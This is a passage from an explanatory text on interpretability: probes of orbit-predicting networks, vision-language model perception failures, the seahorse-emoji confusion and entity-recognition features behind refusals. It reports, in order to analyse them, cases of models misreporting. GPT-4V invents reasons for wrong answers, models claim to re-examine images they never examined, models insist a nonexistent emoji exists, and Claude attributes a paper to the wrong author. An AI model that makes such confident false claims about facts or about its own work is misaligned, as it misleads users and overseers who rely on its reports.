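The trained network only partly captured where the bins lie in space. Liu and colleagues searched for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers representing each bin that best reproduced its true coordinate. The R² was about 0.86. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of about 29 AU, so this R² leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit as the network represents it, the four quarters of the circle were recognisable,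 but the points within each quarter were jumbled.

A network can predict well even if it represents distances poorly. A commuter may know the order of the stations without knowing how far apart they are, and the planet network could similarly learn which tokens tend to follow which. But calculating force requires accurate distances. A distance that is 10% too large makes the calculated gravitational force 17% too small.

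Liu and colleagues studied when a map does form, using simpler data in which a single coordinate swings back and forth. For D training tokens and V bins, the map's shortfall was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. With 7,000 bins, gains from extra data slowed markedly in the largest runs. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Fewer bins are not always better, though, because wide bins make the predicted positions coarse.

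### Three repairs

The more direct repair is to drop the tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have nearby values. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, small errors build up because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Tokens limit this drift by restricting every prediction to a fixed set of positions. When the network used ordinary numbers instead, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

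Their second repair was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary coordinates predicted better than the best networks that used tokens, for every amount of training data.

These two changes gave the network a reliable map but still not a precise representation of force. For that, Liu and colleagues also cut its context, the number of past positions it can use, to two. Newton's laws need no more than that. Two positions show how fast and in which direction the planet is moving, and the force determines how the motion changes:

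next position ≈ current position + (current − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where gravity at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. One time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199) instead, which is the correct point on the circle to three decimals. A network given only the first two positions has to work out the pull of gravity in some form to predict the third.

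When the network had a context length of two, a linear probe could recover the force from it with an R² of about 0.999. Liu and colleagues used simplified data, with one planet per system, the same star throughout and a single time step, so the result doesn't show that the repairs would work on the original ten million solar systems.

### Ellipses instead of forces

When the same kind of network had a context of 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for force. With a context of two positions, the probes read force more accurately than the ellipse, for which R² fell to about 0.9. At intermediate context lengths, the networks shifted steadily from one pattern to the other.

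A network with a long context can fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. On the original task, networks with longer contexts predicted positions more accurately over long spans, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from the last two positions. Training that rewards only accurate positions therefore does not favour learning forces, and the network that represents forces less precisely would score better on a test of accuracy.

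In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares the planet predictor to a person catching a ball, who doesn't need to solve Newton's equations. Liu argues that several world models can work equally well for a single task, and that more varied tasks might favour Newton's. For example, Newton's laws cover chaotic motion as well as elliptical orbits, but ellipses are no help with chaotic motion. Liu goes a little too far in saying that the network of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's laws, since the evidence for ellipses comes from the newer networks, which received ordinary coordinates.

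### Did the original network represent force after all?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that training the network to predict force, as the original experiment did, damaged the internal representation the experiment was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment but applied a linear probe to the network before any such training. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45. After full retraining on force, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

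They found that retraining had mainly altered the deeper layers, where the planet's speed and distance from the star became harder to read. They blame narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the larger test less well, because the stars in those 9,000 training systems had different masses.

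The force that Internò and colleagues recovered was also approximate. The probe was off by about 25% on average, and for Venus the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Their best formula contained Newton's 1/r² along with an unexplained sine term, and in one of the simpler candidates the force grew with distance. Still, given the 0.91 correlation, the later layers had evidently recovered some of the information about distance that the tokens had obscured. The network partly represented force, but not in a form it used when learning a new task from a few examples.

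### What a linear probe can establish

Much of this disagreement depends on linear probes, whose results are easy to overinterpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the main problems. Probes can often extract a good deal of information from a network with random weights, so a high score should be compared with a baseline. A probe may also memorise its training examples, which researchers can check by retraining it on random labels. If it scores 88% on the real labels and 80% on random ones, most of its success comes from memorising. Linear probes generally do better on this check than more complex ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, also notes that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

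In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested this on simulated physics. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and found that a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy perfectly from the network's representation. They then took the representation of one state, replaced the part that encodes energy with the value from another state, and let the network finish its prediction. The prediction changed no more than after a random edit of the same kind. They got the same result for an orbiting body, where the probe's R² for energy was 0.80. They also trained a new output on the pendulum network's features to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The same edit changed that prediction almost exactly as expected.

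In another test, all twelve networks had a perfect probe score for the quantity that mattered. Six relied on a misleading cue instead, and their accuracy fell to 14% on unfamiliar data, while the other six stayed at 100%. The editing test distinguished the two groups, but it can miss a concept that a network stores in several places, because it changes only one of them.

By this standard, neither the 0.91 reported by Internò and colleagues nor the 0.999 reported by Liu and colleagues proves that a network uses force. Liu's result is more convincing because a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without some equivalent of force.

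Whether a network forms a concept can depend on how much doing so lowers its training error. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) describes a network that learned to predict the next item in a sequence. One number determined how strongly each observation depended on the one before. The network could have estimated this number from the sequence, but that would have reduced its prediction error by only about 0.3%, and probes found no trace of the number in any part of the network they tested. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the number directly, the network learned to represent it with the same design, data and amount of training.

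## Vision-language models that cannot tell two pictures apart

Vakalis's network did not learn a quantity that would barely have improved its predictions. A network trained to match photographs with captions can have similar gaps. Few captions mention which way a dog is facing, so recording the direction would barely improve the network's matching. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, get all their information about a picture from a network of this kind.

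### From a picture to an answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A projector converts these lists into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often train the encoder and the language model separately before connecting them.

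OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used encoder, on batches of photographs and their captions. Training moves each photograph's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Suppose the captions are "a dog on a beach", "a red car" and "two cups of tea". Features for dogs and beaches are enough to pick the right caption for the first photograph. A feature for the direction the dog faces would help only if a caption mentioned it.

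If the encoder discards the direction entirely, a photograph of a dog and its mirror image get the same representation and therefore the same answer. As with the lost sign in Su and Zhang's example, retraining the later steps would not help.

### Pairs with nearly the same representation

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of real photographs that look different but have nearly the same representation in CLIP. To judge which photographs look different, they used DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They compared representations by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. From two large image collections, they took pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

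The researchers then found the visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it. In one pair, a dog's head lies on a carpet in one photograph and on the bare floor in the other, and the question is which surface the head is on. The test, called MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so random guessing between two options would score 25%. A model that cannot tell the photographs apart does worse than guessing. It answers "floor" for both, which is right for only one of them, so it gets no credit for the pair.

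In late 2023, most of the models got fewer than 25% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, scored 24.7%, the original LLaVA about 6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V 38.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their mistakes were independent.

GPT-4V also gave reasons for its wrong answers. It said one dog was facing right, citing the position of the tail and body, when the dog was facing left. Vision-language models can produce explanations like this, which sound like reports of what is in a picture, even without a picture. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies in which models described images they had not been given or claimed to re-examine an image without doing so.

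Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions by the kind of detail involved. It found nine kinds:

- orientation and direction
- the presence of a specific feature
- the state or condition of an object
- number
- position relative to other things
- colour and appearance
- physical structure
- written text
- the camera's viewpoint

The researchers then tested ten versions of CLIP and similar encoders without a language model. Each had to match two pictures to two short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each kind of detail. The original CLIP matched about 20% of all pairs, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. Larger networks and more training data clearly helped only with colour and the state of objects. No encoder matched more than four of the 15 orientation pairs, and one with five billion parameters matched only two.

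The kinds of detail that were hard for CLIP, the image encoder, were mostly also hard for the full models. Across the nine kinds, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, another open model. For GPT-4V, the correlation was 0.31. The encoder therefore explains the open models' errors better than those of the strongest model in the study, though nine points are few for a correlation.

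If CLIP has lost a detail, features from another encoder might restore it. Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP's and DINOv2's features for each picture, alternating between the two, and its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, and to 31.3% with higher-resolution pictures. Higher resolution alone had raised the original LLaVA's score by only half a percentage point. The DINOv2 features evidently added useful information, but both models still failed on more than two thirds of the pairs.

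### When the encoder has the information

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about where the failures arise in *Hidden in plain sight*. They connected four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to the same language model and left the encoders unchanged, so they could compare the answers each encoder's representation supports by itself with the full model's answers.

In several of their tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four points labelled A to D. The model has to choose the point that matches, such as the same part of another animal. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its representation at the marked point with those at the four candidates and chose the most similar, which requires no training. For a task about which of two objects is closer to the camera, they trained a small network to estimate depth from the encoder's representation.

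They also asked each full model the same questions about a blank picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with CLIP as the encoder.

| Task | Chance | CLIP alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Same point in a changed scene | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of a similar object | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
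| Which picture has the same art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Which object is different | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of these tasks, the full models did little better with the picture than without it. Accuracy fell even further with DINOv2, which found the same point in a changed scene 81.9% of the time alone but only 17.0% of the time as part of a full model. The full models also favoured certain answer letters, and the pattern was much the same when the picture was blank.

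Fu and colleagues looked for the step at which the information became useless. They repeated the comparison on representations inside the projector and the language model. It generally kept working until the last layer, where performance fell on a few tasks, so the information had reached the language model. Using 1,000 training examples to adjust the question's wording helped only slightly.

The researchers then trained one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters in each part. On most tasks, training the language model raised accuracy the most. The language model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each step, also shifted towards the marked points. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that the language model could use the encoder's information after moderate training.

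In the table's comparison, the full model had more to do than the encoder. The encoder test supplied the points' locations and the method for using them, whereas the full model had to find the letters in the picture and work out the method from the question. These extra steps may explain part of the gap between their results.

### Two tests of absence

Two pictures can have very similar representations that still record a detail in which the pictures differ, so Tong and colleagues can be wrong when they infer from the similarity that the detail is missing. Suppose an encoder represents a dog facing right as (10, 1) and the same dog facing left as (10, −1). The cosine similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, which is above their threshold, yet the sign of the second number always gives the direction. Their search also compared only one summary list of numbers per picture, while LLaVA receives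 256 lists for different parts of the picture.

Fu and colleagues infer that information is present when a simple readout can recover it. As with any probe, a failed readout is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form the readout can't use. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes this point about CLIP. Comparing similarities picks up mainly what a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's embeddings can recover, while a language model can also use more complicated patterns. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, likewise find that language models can partly make up for weak visual features.

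MMVP consists of pairs of pictures selected because CLIP represents them almost identically, while Fu and colleagues chose tasks that depend on what an encoder can extract from the picture alone. Neither selection shows how often each problem occurs in ordinary use.

The evidence for an encoder problem is strongest for details such as orientation. CLIP itself could hardly match these details to a description, and larger encoders did not fix the problem. The language model better explains the failures in matching points and judging depth, because the readout worked on those tasks and the full model failed. Some of the MMVP failures could also come from the language model. A probe trained to read the dog's direction from all 256 lists would test this more directly than measuring the similarity of two summaries.

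The disagreement affects how to repair these models. Tong and colleagues recommend better encoders. Fu and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of their six tasks, but full models built on it were not the best on any. Fu and colleagues do agree that encoders need improvement, because people still recognise three-dimensional shapes much better than encoders do.

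### Details without a name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, suggest that language models fail to use information they receive from a picture because training teaches them to turn whatever is in it into words and then reason about the words. This works for a bicycle pedal, which has a common name, but badly for the joint between two tubes of the frame. Most people couldn't name that joint either, but they can easily point to it on another bicycle.

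In a matching task, some points had a well-known name and others did not. The larger version of Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones when it reasoned in writing first. Directly comparing its internal representations matched 68.6% and 61.6%, respectively. The model therefore used nearly all of the available information for named points and much less of it for unnamed ones.

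The gap was wider with drawn shapes. The same model matched familiar shapes such as stars and circles 99.7% of the time, but random squiggles only 57.1%, although its representations contained enough information for 86.1% accuracy on the squiggles. Written reasoning lowered the squiggle score to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues found that the model made up descriptions of the squiggles and was misled by them.

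They also found the word nearest to the representation at each layer. In Google's Gemma 3, the nearest words for a star were unrelated for about 30 layers, then became "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". The squiggles had no distinct nearest word at any layer.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, which closed much of the gap. Training on the matching task itself worked even better. After that training, the squiggles' representations corresponded less closely to distinct words than they did after training on names, so the models had apparently learned to compare the shapes directly. This supports Fu and colleagues' account and suggests that the language model had information about the shapes but lacked a method for comparing them.

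### Five-legged pumas

A model can also get a picture wrong because it gives its usual answer for that subject. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image-editing software to add one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time on average, though they had made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures.

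The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The models' average accuracy over all seven kinds of picture was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the usual version. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. Repeating each experiment five times changed the models' average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the errors were consistent.

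These errors come mainly from a strong expectation rather than a missing concept. The models have the concept of a leg and can output the number five. A probe also recovered the number of legs from vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy. Those encoders must have come from other models, because the five models in the main test are not open to inspection.

A strong expectation can override good evidence. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that a puma has four legs rather than five, then sees a picture that is 100 times more likely if it has five. The combined odds are still 100 to 1 for four. Stronger evidence could reverse those odds, but no evidence could do so for a learner that had no way to represent a five-legged puma.

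In one experiment, Vo and colleagues weakened the expectation by removing the background from the pictures. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.12%. In another, they strengthened the expectation by writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, and accuracy fell by two to six points.

Expectation only partly explains the errors, however. Without the background, more than a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor the expected ones, compared with about 7% with it, as the models miscounted in more ordinary ways. The grids had no usual version for the models to remember, yet 56% of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

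Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture hardly helped. Showing them examples of five-legged animals did not help, and some models replied that the examples might be wrong. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo, averaged 36.02%.

### Scores in 2026

The 2024 scores on MMVP no longer describe current models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) lists MMVP among the tests now largely saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, and concludes that models can often read a picture even when the wording of the question doesn't hint at the answer. *AMVICC* (2026) retested 11 models and found that the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, was weak in only one category, counting.

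The questions and pictures have been public since 2024, so some of the improvement may come from models having already seen them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested this with optical illusions. Many models gave the same answer even after the researchers changed the picture to make the opposite answer right. A high score on the original illusions may therefore come from memory.

Models also have much room to improve on newer tests. *BabyVision* (2026) tests visual abilities that children develop before they can speak, such as following a line or spotting a small difference. In January 2026 the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while people scored 94.1%. The paper attributes the gap to a "verbalization bottleneck" that discards whatever a model cannot describe. Shahgir and colleagues give a similar explanation.

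Developers have tried to repair several parts of these models:

- *Encoders.* *GenHancer* (2025) trains CLIP further with the help of a small image-generating network. Generating a picture requires details that a caption leaves out, so this training can improve CLIP's representation of orientation, colour and quantity.
- *Training data.* Direct practice helped with both squiggles and counting. It has to cover the right task, though, and Fu and colleagues do not propose training on each task as a general solution.
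- *Resolution.* Larger pictures made little difference to either the MMVP pairs or the altered animals. They should help more with details that are too small for the encoder to register.
- *Image tools.* Some models can crop or enlarge a picture before they answer. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, tools raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used them on fewer than a third of the questions, but its accuracy kept rising the longer it did.

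The companies behind the leading models publish too little about their training to show which of these changes mattered most.

*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and eight other models. No model scored above 45.3% on reading text in pictures or above 50.0% on visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did worse than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at colour perception, so newer models have not improved evenly on every kind of detail. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, the other eight models all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three attempts. *HumanSightBench* takes these shared failures as evidence of a common limitation. But a wrong answer does not show whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model did not use it, and outside researchers cannot probe closed models to find out.

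## Language models asked for things that do not exist

The vision-language models had trouble with shapes that have no name. In 2025, several language models had the reverse problem with the seahorse emoji, which people can name but which is not in Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer its own number. When people asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for one, it often said the emoji existed and then printed a different animal.

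Tangermann describes several of these answers in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. GPT-5 printed fish, a squid, a unicorn and a dragon, correcting itself and trying again. One answer presented the unicorn as the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 printed a unicorn and then a wave, retracted both, and still wrote that the standard set "definitely" included a seahorse. Google's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, correctly answered that no seahorse emoji exists.

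heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI also got it right. Both were able to cite a blog post about the failure, so they may have answered correctly only because people had already written about it. Even GPT-5 did not always fail. One user reported that its slower "thinking" mode took nearly two minutes and then answered that no such emoji exists.

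The wrong answers contain two separate errors, a claim that the emoji exists and a fish or unicorn printed in its place.

### Why a seahorse seemed likely

Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, wrote the blog post. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's two suggestions for why models assert that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember one, and the models may have learned from their writing. Or the models may have generalised from other animals, since fish, dolphins, whales, crabs and octopuses all have emoji. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

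Both explanations could be true. Asking models about other plausible but nonexistent emoji that few people claim to remember would help to distinguish them. If the models generalised, they made the same kind of mistake as KataGo did with rings, applying a rule that is nearly always right to a case where it fails. A model can't work out which animals have an emoji from a general rule, so it has to memorise the list or look it up.

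### How the output layer picks a fish

A language model writes one token (usually a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, its layers turn the text so far into a final vector, a list of numbers that describes what should come next. The output layer works like the last layer of an image classifier, with every token in the model's vocabulary as a class. Each token has its own weight vector, which gives its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

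Suppose the vectors have only three entries, for "horse", "sea" and "emoji", the vocabulary contains only three tokens, and the model has built the final vector (2, 3, 4) for a seahorse emoji. The result would be as follows.

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 7 | 66.5% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 24.5% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 9.0% |

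A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have a logit of 9 and a probability of 83%. Without that emoji, its probability is distributed among the other tokens, and the fish becomes the most likely output. The final vector still represents a seahorse emoji, but the softmax probabilities do not show that the best match is missing.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, and few have such a simple meaning. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang, in which the vector is roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji" and the fish is the closest token the output layer can produce.

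This also explains the strings of corrections. Once the model has printed a fish emoji, it reads that emoji as part of the text at the next step. It can identify the fish as the wrong animal, but it still has no evidence that the right emoji doesn't exist, so it prints another. Tangermann attributes the behaviour to an eagerness to please the user, which might help explain why the model first answers yes, but not why it prints a fish.

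### Reading the layers before the last

Vogel looked for the seahorse with the logit lens, a tool that the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced. The post studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers and changes this vector from layer to layer. The output layer normally takes only the final vector as input. But the earlier vectors have the same length, so applying the output layer to them gives a list of the tokens that each layer's vector most resembles. In GPT-2, these lists often made sense well before the last layer.

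*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found something in the model's late layers that works like "seahorse + emoji". The model therefore represented the concept internally but did not output it.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, notes that readings from intermediate layers can be unreliable, especially in the early layers, because training never prepares these layers for the output layer. The study uses only the last ten layers and does not assume that what can be read there causes the output. A researcher could test for causation in the seahorse case by removing the "sea" part of the vector and checking whether the model prints a horse.

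Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails, so more facts would not help. This is partly right, because the gap in the vocabulary explains why the model prints a fish. But a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the emoji exists is wrong about Unicode, and a complete list of emoji could correct it. Unlike the forecasting models in *FactoryBench*, which had no way to write the right answer, a language model can always print "no".

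Spicker also writes that a model cannot output an emoji added to Unicode after its training. This is too strong, because many models can assemble a character from several tokens, each standing for part of its code. Such a model could print a new emoji if it produced the right code, but it could not print a seahorse emoji, which has no code.

A rare word can cause the opposite error. Spicker describes user reports about "ununderstandable", which is formed like "unbelievable" but appears in hardly any dictionary. Some models denied that it was a word, and others defined it wrongly. Spicker could not verify all the reports. In this case the models could write the word, since they can build it from smaller pieces.

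In March 2026, Spicker wrote that models almost never say the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. But the essay reports no new tests, and two companies' models had already given the right answer in 2025, so current models may no longer make this error.

### Features for names a model can recall

A made-up person is a harder case than a made-up emoji, because no complete list of people exists for a model to memorise. The model needs a way to tell names it has learned facts about from names it hasn't.

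Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a distinction between known and unknown names. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's representation as a sum of recurring patterns:

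representation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant.

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each a is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training penalises the autoencoder for every nonzero strength, so it learns to describe each representation with only a few patterns, and people can often work out what those patterns respond to.

The researchers scored each pattern by subtracting how often it was active on known names from how often it was active on unknown ones. A pattern active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They then chose the pattern whose lowest score in any category was highest, so that they would not pick one that was active only on obscure basketball players.

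The best "unknown" feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", to a film called *20 Angry Men* and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Another feature responded to the real names and titles. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' supposed training cutoff, and the "unknown" features were more active on those too. The best features were in the middle layers.

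### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name, it wrote "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person.

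The researchers traced the reply to a group of "can't answer" features that were active by default whenever someone asked the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names, which seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared, increased their activity. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball".

Both teams then changed the strength of these features and observed the effect on the answers. In the table, "up" means the researchers increased a feature's strength, and "down" means they reduced it.

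| Model | Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown names | "Unknown" up | Declined almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown names | "Known" up | Declined slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown names | "Unknown" removed from the weights | Declined much less often |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | "Known answer" up | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | "Known answer" down | Sometimes gave uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical" |
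| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" up | Did not decline |

These experiments are better evidence than a probe because they show that the features affect the answer, but they have weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a vector about twice as large as the representation, and the effects were smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The Anthropic team also needed unusually strong changes, and the last result in the table didn't fit their explanation. The team concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

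Ferrando and colleagues also found part of how the feature affects the answer. Attention heads are components that move information from one token to another, and some of Gemma's carry facts from a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads gave less weight to unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature on a familiar name, the heads gave less weight to that name too.

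The features came from the base version of Gemma, before Google trained it to act as an assistant, but they also controlled whether the assistant version declined to answer. The later training had apparently linked a distinction already present in the base model to the new response of declining.

### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

The Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their team, it declined to name one.

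Karpathy's name activated some of the same "known answer" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly. These features suppressed the ones that lead the model to decline, even though the model could not recall a paper by Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined.

The model's mistake was to answer at all. Once it had started, the ImageNet paper was a good guess, because Karpathy works on the same subject. The model had a feature for whether it recognised the person, but the question required a narrower distinction, whether it had learned which papers that person wrote. A model that recognises a name has usually learned some facts about the person, so in training the broader feature would be right most of the time. It fails for people famous enough for the model to recognise but whose work it has hardly learned.

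The narrower distinction may be partly represented. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predicted wrong answers when a small Gemma model had not declined to answer. The best one separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". The model's representation therefore contained some information about the coming error, although the model still answered.

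Asking Gemma 2 directly did not reliably reveal which names it recognized. When asked whether it was sure it knew a player or a film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Turning up the "known" and "unknown" features shifted its answer, though only slightly for unknown names.

### Letters hidden inside word pieces

Unlike names and emoji, letters usually do not appear in a model's input, because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number, much as the planet predictor received its coordinates. Llama 2, for example, splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling" and receives two numbers, neither of which encodes the fact that the word contains two l's. Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" became a well-known way to make models fail, although duncan.dev wrote in 2025 that it had worked on most of them "until recently".

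The letters can be recovered, unlike the lost sign in Su and Zhang's example, because a given token always stands for the same letters. A model that has learned how each token is spelled could work out the count.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructs another hidden quantity, the number of characters in a line. Many documents in its training data have a fixed line width, so to predict where a line ends, the model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break and judge whether the next word will fit.

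With a limit of 40 characters per line, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters, including spaces. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so the line has to break before "fathers".

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

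Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation through the model:

1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. They also estimate the width of the line.
2. Attention heads compare the two and estimate how many characters remain.
3. Later steps compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word doesn't fit, the model predicts a line break.

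After the first layer, a linear probe could read the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count with ten features rather than a single number. Each feature responds to a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Together they trace a curve, and the point along the curve gives the count. Another set of probes had a typical error of about five characters, so the early estimate is fairly rough.

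The researchers also checked whether the model uses the count. When they removed the part of the representation that contained it, predictions became much worse mainly where the next token was a line break. In one text where the current line had 42 characters, they replaced the representation of that count with the average representation for other counts, and the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Liao and Cao's pendulum network had failed this kind of test.

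Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes without tracing the features, and made little progress. They later realised that, as in the early work on Othello, they had trained the probes to read quantities the model does not represent cleanly.

A model gains a lot from learning the count because line breaks are common in its training data and it cannot predict them well otherwise. Much smaller models also learn to predict line breaks. But few documents depend on how many r's a word contains, so a model gains little from learning that, just as Vakalis's network gained little from learning its missing number.

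The result shows that a model can learn to represent a concept missing from its input if the input still determines the concept and training rewards the model for using it. It does not show that Claude 3.5 Haiku could count letters of a particular kind, because a model can learn that a token is seven characters long without learning which characters they are.

### Invented terms and nonsense questions in 2026

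A single missing emoji makes a poor long-term test because later models may be trained on text about it. *PhantomBench* (2026) automatically generates new examples to test whether models decline to answer when they should. It recombines words or parts of words from real terms and names, then discards any result that appears in a very large collection of web text. It uses the remaining terms in questions of varying difficulty.

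The filter is necessary because a plausible combination of terms often names something real. Combining "nuclear chemistry" and "systems biology", for example, could give "systems chemistry", which is a real field. But a phrase that nobody has used online may still have an obvious meaning. If a model explains what such a phrase would probably mean and makes clear that the term isn't established, it hasn't necessarily invented a fact.

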